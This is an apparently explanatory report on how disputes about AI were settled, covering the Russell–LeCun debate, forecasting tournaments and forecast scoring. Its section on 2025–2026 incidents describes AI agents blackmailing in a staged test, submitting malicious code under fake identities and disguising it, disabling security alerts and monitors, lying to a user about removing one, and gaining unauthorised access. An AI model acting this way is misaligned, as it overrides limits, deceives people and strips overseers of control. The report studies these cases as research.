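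Russell's calculation describes an ideal agent that maximises its reward. Training may not produce anything like that agent, and LeCun said the systems of 2019 were nothing like it, because people trained them in advance and they then did their task without regard to any objective.

### What would have counted as evidence

None of the participants proposed a test. Russell regarded the coffee example as a mathematical observation that no experiment could overturn. He cited social media as evidence that people do build bad objectives into systems. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, no longer chose content to maximise clicks. Russell took this as proof that a company had given a powerful system the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that companies can correct such mistakes.

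Bengio thought the central disagreement was over whether people could handle the gap between what they want and what they tell a machine to do. He was unsure they could, though it seemed reasonable to hope so. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

LeCun came closest to naming a condition when he wrote that, until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". He meant a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. Language model agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do this to some extent.

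### Tests and incidents

In 2025 most of the evidence came from staged tests. Anthropic had models from several companies act as an email assistant at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair, and some did so in most runs. Anthropic acknowledged that it had left the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

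However, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, then found the behaviour outside a simulation. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

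In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the behaviour to be severe overreach and dishonesty.

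ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents during ordinary coding work that OpenAI disclosed in October. One agent took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch off alerts to the company's security team. Another removed a monitor from a program and then told the user it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

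Published incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic provided some context by searching about 481 million transcripts, mostly by computer, for cases in which its models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as serious. The search did not include AISI's test, and it would have missed an agent that lied to a user without going online.

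The claim that AI systems would not deceive or resist oversight unless someone built them to was therefore wrong. LeCun and Zador's narrower claim about domination has not been disproved, because none of the agents in these 2026 incidents was trying to take power or to survive for its own sake.

### Four explanations

Researchers have several explanations for this behaviour, and each leads to different expectations.

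| Explanation | What we would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| A means to a goal | Models deceive or evade oversight when it helps, whatever the goal, and stop when it doesn't |
| Over-persistence in a task | It happens mostly on hard tasks, and less when the model is free to give up |
| Imitation of text | It depends on what the model read in training, and on how far the situation resembles it |
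| Poorly contained tests | Models stop trying once a test has clear limits |

The last is from LeCun, who said in October 2026 that the agents in the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain a test. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling the incidents "totally preventable".

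This fits Anthropic's four incidents well. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. It fits AISI's test less well, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI did accept part of the blame, because it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

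Poor containment explains how an attack could reach real people, but not why a model attempted one. If the agents were doing what people asked, the incidents also support Russell's earlier warning that an ordinary objective could lead to harm nobody requested.

AISI investigated the attempt itself in a study of alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the code, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that this would harm a real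 person.

They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Clear limits therefore prevented most attacks, as LeCun would expect, but not all. The instruction might have worked better in the original task description than in a summary.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because it was trying to finish the task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion.

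This favours over-persistence as the explanation, as does the faulty task description that led the agent, in some runs, to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty description can't explain all of the misbehaviour.

Over-persistence and Omohundro's argument are also hard to separate, since an agent that lies to complete a task is using the lie as a means to a goal. Cases where evading oversight does not help with the current task would help distinguish them. One of OpenAI's agents removed the monitor to make its program match another one, which over-persistence could explain. If agents also remove monitors when the task doesn't call for it, over-persistence is not enough to explain their behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports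 that OpenAI had not decided whether the explanation was overzealous obedience or a tendency to evade monitoring, and that the company is developing tests for the second.

Imitation is the least tested of the four. Language models learn from text that includes accounts of real fraud and stories about machines that turn on people. LeCun and Zador had complained that science fiction treats this plot almost as a law of nature. A model might be continuing a familiar story, which seems more plausible for the blackmail test than for a routine coding job. Researchers could check by training two otherwise identical models, one with such text and one without.

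### Do stronger models do it more?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They read the models' written reasoning to find out why the models made no attempt in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
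| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with each release. GPT-5.5 scored zero, but this is only limited reassurance because the model mostly held back when it met or expected practical obstacles. But GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so it might behave differently if it believed real people were involved.

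Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. They also raised the possibility that someone was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or better at recognising a test.

Omohundro's argument implies that the problem will grow with capability unless designers prevent it. LeCun, who does not expect language models to lead to real intelligence, says he has "zero concerns" about the incidents. Better evidence would have to come from records of what models do in ordinary work, or from tests they can't distinguish from it.

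## How participants changed their views afterwards

Evidence can settle a dispute about AI without changing the minds of the people who were wrong. Those people responded in five main ways in the nine cases:

- **Conceding and paying.** John McCarthy sent David Levy a cheque in 1978, when no program had beaten Levy in time.
- **Conceding the test but denying that it measured the claim.** Gary Marcus accepted that Scott Alexander had won the image bet, but not that the pictures showed compositionality.
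- **Crediting the result to the losing side's method.** François Chollet took o3's score on his puzzles as support for his view that language models needed a new method.
- **Narrowing the claim.** After Deep Blue's victory, Hubert Dreyfus argued that chess is a closed game, cut off from the rest of life.
- **Leaving the field.** Yann LeCun worked on image compression for about five years while neural networks were out of favour.

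People who leave may keep their opinions, as LeCun did.

A person who later narrows their claim may be clarifying what they originally meant or making an excuse. It helps to check whether they made the narrower claim before the evidence arrived. The table covers one person or group from each case.

| Case | Who | Response | Had they made the narrower claim before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hidden layers | Minsky and Papert | Accepted that small networks had learned, but denied that large ones would | Yes. In 1969 they warned of limits that appear when a small model is scaled up |
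| Chess and Go | Dreyfus | Narrowed the claim to activities less closed than chess | Partly. In 1965 he stressed that nobody can list every fact relevant to a horse race, but he also expected little progress in chess |
| Language without rules | Some linguists | Accepted that the machines work, but denied that they reveal anything about people | Partly. A reviewer wrote in 1988 that the statistical approach was not science, but also that it was mistaken |
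| Very large networks | Jitendra Malik | Conceded, after his own team had tested the networks | He made no narrower claim |
| Adversarial examples | Lu, Sibai and colleagues | Narrowed the claim to object detectors, then made a sign that fooled detectors | Yes. Their first tests used a detector |
| Learning from few examples | Chollet | Credited o3's score to a new method | Partly. He had recommended a search through programs, not sentences |
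| Scaling | Marcus | Conceded the image bet, but denied that it measured compositionality | Yes. In 2022 he objected that the bet used too few scenes |
| Original mathematics | Paul Christiano | Conceded the Olympiad bet | Yes. He had given a separate, lower estimate for the hardest problem, which AI did not solve |
| Deception and oversight | LeCun | Blamed badly designed tests | Partly. In 2019 he argued that competent designers would be able to add safeguards |

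Most of these people had made their narrower claims before they lost. That is weak evidence of consistency, because anyone who writes about AI for years will have said something that resembles almost any later excuse. A stricter test is whether they said in advance which results would leave their view intact. Christiano came closest to doing this, by attaching a number to each claim. Marcus did it for the image bet but not for his essay about deep learning hitting a wall, since he explained only months later that he had mainly meant compositionality. A claim first made after the result can still be true, but it needs to be tested against new evidence.

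A winner can change their mind too, as Levy did after the Toronto match.

### Paying people to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether argument alone could bring people's views closer together. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people whose probability forecasts had been accurate in earlier tournaments.

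The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to estimate the chances of various disasters, explain their reasoning and try to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute instead paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

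The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, call this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence carefully, because another informed person's estimate is itself evidence. They think people more likely looked for support for what they already believed, especially on questions where no result would soon embarrass them. Consistent with this explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term.

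Some participants blamed the format. One had never had a good discussion in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. Another waited more than a week for most replies and never felt connected to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous users.

### A disagreement about speed

The institute's next project dealt with some of these complaints. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, writing and talking on video calls. Half were experts concerned about AI, and the other half, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical of the danger. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

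"Existential catastrophe" here meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The table shows each group's median answers.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same question, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
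| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group's estimate fell by five points, and argument was only part of the reason. Six of its members became less worried, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

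Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. The researchers also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

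The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance that METR would find this ability. If it did, they would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. A consistent person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If METR didn't find the ability, which the sceptics thought about 99% likely, a consistent sceptic would therefore lower their estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. So someone may expect a question to change their estimate very little even if one answer would raise it tenfold. Taking both possible answers into account, the researchers expected this question to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

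The two groups disagreed much more about how fast things would happen than about whether AI was dangerous. This disagreement came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually does. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. It also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

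In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. Both groups might change their views if they saw their peers do so. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people would take it as a sign that surprising new information had appeared.

Researchers who run studies together with their opponents report more change in their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had done this. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theories. The figures rely on scholars' descriptions of themselves and their opponents, so they don't directly measure changes in belief. These scholars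 also had new results to look at, whereas the forecasters in 2023 mostly had each other's arguments.

### The same question nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute has since measured how people's views change as AI advances. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in June 2025, includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy specialists and superforecasters. The institute asked them in the summer of 2025 how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and asked them again in April and May 2026.

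The answers use a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each person divides 100% among the levels, so someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 has an expected level of 7.5.

Among the experts and superforecasters, 264 people answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages, along with those for members of the public:

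| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Some participants' answers changed by more than the averages did, in both directions. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level, and 11% fell by more than a level. Some of this may be noise, because people are unlikely to divide up probabilities in quite the same way twice, nine months apart.

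The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Four months of argument in the tournament had produced no comparable change. The questions and many of the people were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits what the sceptics said in 2023, that they would respond more to demonstrations than to theory. The second survey closed months before AI solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, so it doesn't show how the panel reacted to those results.

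### Hofstadter, Christiano and Patel

Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was a prominent critic of neural language models. In an interview posted on 29 June 2023, he said that AI's progress was overturning everything he used to believe. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* reproduces much of the interview.

Hofstadter started programming in about 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. He concluded that computers were rigid and would take hundreds of years to come close to a human mind. He named several developments that together had undermined this belief: Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, the Go programs, better machine translation, and finally language models that could answer difficult questions. According to the post, he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, so his views probably changed more gradually than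 the interview suggests.

Hofstadter was especially surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction. Readers replied that a language model uses each word it writes as input for the next, which gives it a kind of loop. Hofstadter still held some of his earlier views. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as perfectly reliable authorities.

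Christiano had said in advance that losing the Olympiad bet might raise his probability of extremely powerful AI by 2040 to 40%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his later view as a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. This change was much larger than he had expected from the bet alone.

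On 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

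He gives two main reasons. First, after three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because it used AI in its research. Second, he had seen how quickly AI improved at mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI companies need this less, because they mainly want methods that measurably improve their models, even if no one understands why they work.

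Patel too kept part of his earlier position. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), posted on 24 November, he still says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and suppose it can automate all office work.

Patel's new forecast is untested, and other informed people have responded differently to the same events. Three days later, in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

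### Does science advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for this effect in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the small fields of 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active, with similar fields whose eminent researchers had survived.

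After a star scientist's death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control of money or journals to keep outsiders out, and outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge them.

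This supports part of Planck's saying, since a star's death can open up a field. But the study counted papers and grants, not beliefs, so it doesn't show that the stars or their collaborators refused to change their minds. Azoulay and colleagues cite earlier studies of scientific revolutions that found little evidence that established scientists accept new ideas more slowly than novices do. They also warn against applying their own results to fields organised differently.

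Computer vision turned to neural networks within about two years, much too quickly for the deaths of older researchers to explain the change. Established researchers such as Malik changed their minds too, and the field shifted while Minsky was still alive and unconvinced. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that when a new idea is powerful enough, resisting it puts researchers at a serious disadvantage. This was true in computer vision, where anyone who kept using hand-designed features would lose the next contest.

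### When holding firm is reasonable

Stubbornness sometimes pays off. LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks through years of ridicule, and they were right.

Losing one prediction may be only weak evidence against a broad view. If we take the chance of an Olympiad gold medal as 8% on Christiano's view and 16% on Yudkowsky's, the medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who was 80% confident in Christiano's broader picture of AI and 20% confident in Yudkowsky's should therefore have moved from odds of 4 to 1 in Christiano's favor to 2 to 1, and would still be 67% confident in Christiano's picture.

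The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions to be resolved had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Their record over those few years therefore did not show whose view of the year 2100 deserved more trust.

If the same person lost five independent bets like this one, their odds would go from 4 to 1 in favour of Christiano's picture to 8 to 1 against it, leaving them only 11% confident in it. But forecasts about AI are seldom independent. A single improvement in training can make models better at mathematics, programming and puzzles in the same year, so someone who failed to foresee it may lose three bets because of one mistake.

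## Which features of a disagreement predicted the side that was right

The six signs below might have helped observers decide whom to believe before the evidence arrived. They include whether one side was extrapolating a measured trend or had worked with the method in question. None of the signs was reliable. Two of them fit seven of the nine cases, but so does siding with whoever thought machines would succeed, and that rule does badly at predicting dates. Forecasts made in advance are better evidence, and they support following trends and combining many opinions more than trusting any one camp.

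### Six signs in nine cases

Scoring the signs requires choosing one winning side per case. In seven cases, the winners thought machines could do something that others doubted. In another, the winners doubted that anyone would soon fix adversarial examples. In the remaining case, the winners expected AI systems to deceive people or resist oversight without being built to.

A sign fits a case if it points to the side that was right. Each row of the table omits cases where both sides or neither side showed the sign. Some of these scores are judgement calls.

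| Sign | Cases it fits | Cases that go the other way | Clearest counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who argue that something is impossible in principle are wrong | Chess and Go, language, adversarial examples, scaling | None | Minsky and Papert proved that a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or |
| People who extrapolate a measured trend are right | Scaling | None | OpenAI's 2020 rule made models too large for their training text |
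| People who rely on general methods and more computation are right | Hidden layers, chess and Go, language, large networks, few examples, scaling, mathematics | Adversarial examples | Adversarial training is general and uses a lot of computation, but progress has been slow |
| People who generalise from the failures of current systems are wrong | The same seven | Adversarial examples | Most defences tested in 2018 failed, and so did all thirteen tested in 2020 |
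| People who name a measurable test in advance are right | None | Large networks, adversarial examples, few examples | Malik asked networks to succeed on realistic pictures, and they did |
| People with direct experience of the method are right | Language, large networks, few examples | Adversarial examples | The designers of the failed defences knew them better than anyone |

Arguments from principle did badly unless they were proofs. Dreyfus was wrong about chess, LeCun about language models, and the designers of the random resizing defence about the attack they had called impossible. Minsky and Papert's theorems are still correct, but many readers applied them to networks they did not cover. It is therefore worth checking which systems a proof covers.

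Naming a test did not help anyone pick the right side. When only one side named a test, it was mostly sceptics describing what would convince them, and machines later passed it. Malik, Lu's group and Chollet were not necessarily worse judges than sceptics who named no test, as their mistakes are easier to see because they said what to look for. In the chess, image and Olympiad bets, both sides accepted the same test, so having one did not indicate which side was right.

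Experience is hard to use to predict which side is right because both sides often have it. Minsky had built a learning machine before he doubted that adding layers to a neural network would help. LeCun and Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, disagreed about whether people could keep advanced AI under control.

The cases are least informative about whether extrapolating trends predicted the right side, because few of the disputants had a trend to extrapolate. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that there was almost no trend in Olympiad performance to go by.

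### Why siding with the optimists is not enough

The sign about general methods and the sign about current failures each fit the seven cases where machines succeeded and no others. Always siding with the optimists would also have been right in those seven, so the scores alone cannot show that general methods mattered.

Optimists seem to have been right most often when they relied on a method that improved with more data and computation. Lenat was optimistic about Cyc, which relied on knowledge entered by hand, but it never became able to learn on its own. The designers of defences against adversarial examples were also optimistic, and most of their special techniques failed.

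Even then, it predicted dates poorly. Someone who had bet on the optimists' dates for chess would have lost in 1967, 1978 and the early 1990s. Papert lost his bet even though he was right that much larger computers might solve the problem.

Seven out of nine is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that a worthless sign has a 50% chance of fitting each case. Nine cases can turn out in 2⁹ = 512 equally likely ways. Of these, 36 give exactly seven fits, nine give eight and one gives nine, so the chance of seven or more is

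(36 + 9 + 1)/512 = 9.0%

If six signs are independent and have no predictive value, the chance that at least one fits seven or more cases is 1 − 0.91⁶, or about 43%. The chance is lower here because the signs overlap, but anyone who chooses signs after seeing the results can easily pick ones that fit.

The choice of cases also favours optimists, since people best remember the sceptics who were refuted. For a fair test, researchers would choose the features first, record disputes as they arise, and include those that are never resolved. Forecasting tournaments come closer to this because their questions are set before anyone knows the answers.

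### Two ways to score a forecast

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, named after a 1950 paper, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version is

(p − x)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Perfect confidence in the right answer scores 0, perfect confidence in the wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

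Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on an Olympiad gold medal shows how this works, treating their forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%:

| | Christiano, 8% | Yudkowsky, 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a gold medal, as happened | 0.846 | 0.706 |
| Score if there had been no gold medal | 0.006 | 0.026 |

Yudkowsky's forecast did better than the other, but both did much worse than a forecast of 50% would have. His was the better forecast if the true chance of a gold medal was above 12%, the midpoint between the two, and one result isn't enough to determine whether it was.

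A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift our confidence from one view to another. It is the probability of the result on one view divided by its probability on the other. The gold medal gives a ratio of 0.16/0.08 = 2 in favour of Yudkowsky's view, and no gold medal would have given 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in favour of Christiano's. Christiano said in advance that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if there was a gold medal, and that he himself would gain an eighth of a bit if there wasn't, where each bit doubles the odds.

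The same difference between two forecasts can be large by likelihood ratio and small by Brier score. If the forecasts had been 1% and 2%, the likelihood ratio would still have been 2, but the Brier scores would have been almost identical, at 0.980 and 0.960.

Doubling the odds may also be too much. One reader of Christiano's post objected that neither man had put much effort into the question and suggested shifting the odds by only about 5%. The bet compared a few hours of thought on each side, but people wanted to know whose broader picture of AI was right. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion about weights to a footnote.

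Another reader had given a 30% chance of a gold medal, which was a better forecast than either man's, with a Brier score of 0.49. When someone asked why, the reader had only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. A single success like this could be due to insight or luck.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The persuasion tournament of 2022 offers more questions to score. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. On four outcomes in AI, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the average probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

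| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (a language benchmark) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did, though both groups underestimated it. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but the evidence is much weaker than that because the same improvements in language models led to all four results.

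The experts were also more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology. They predicted a median 2024 cost of $3.50 a kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts' lead on the AI questions may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology.

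Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so their accuracy does not show that extending a trend would have predicted the AI results.

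Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than assuming no change, but none that it was more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. The results showed no link between accuracy and views on long-term risk, but this may change when more questions come due in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

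Forecasters showed the same weakness in other contests about AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected from 2021 to 2023. Progress on benchmarks such as MATH was much faster than most forecasters expected, and superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated it most. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, while the superforecasters still underestimated progress. This is some evidence that people with direct experience are more likely to be right, though the best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site.

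Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found no overall bias in the forecasts. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that all of these measures are informative about AI, since one tracked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

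### Forecasting one year ahead

People did better on benchmarks in a survey that asked them around the end of 2024 about 2025. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran it with 421 forecasters, many of them newcomers to AI who expected rapid change. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
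|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised some of the starting scores, to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the increases were easier to foresee than they appear in the table. A one-year forecast is also easier than the three-year ones in the tournament.

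Epoch AI thinks people guessed too low on Cybench partly because they did not extrapolate its trend. Some also thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

Trends were less useful for predicting revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Many people had reasonably assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew almost fivefold from about $6.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

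Forecasters overestimated some real-world effects and underestimated others. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

People who expected machines to surpass humans at every job by 2030 forecast the next year's benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. If anything, the second group did slightly better. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the next decade.

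Another possible sign is the record of the people making the claim. The journalist Dylan Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that in 2015 he dismissed warnings about powerful AI because few people took them seriously and because they relied on speculation about machines that did not exist. He now gives much more weight to the community that made those warnings, and cites the accurate 2025 forecasts of Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came third and fourteenth in the AI Digest survey.

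Both are good forecasters, but their rankings are better evidence about them than about everyone who shares their concerns. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, earlier futurists whose predictions often went badly wrong, as a warning against trusting speculation too readily.

### Older forecasts and an error in a spreadsheet

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 forecasts of when AI would match human intelligence, some dating from the 1950s. Of these, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, long enough that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could test, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

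Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also wrongly reported that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and some people appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find it because the data were public.

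Armstrong then compared four groups, using newer labels for the same collection of forecasts:

| Group | Forecast AI in 10 to 25 years | Forecast AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

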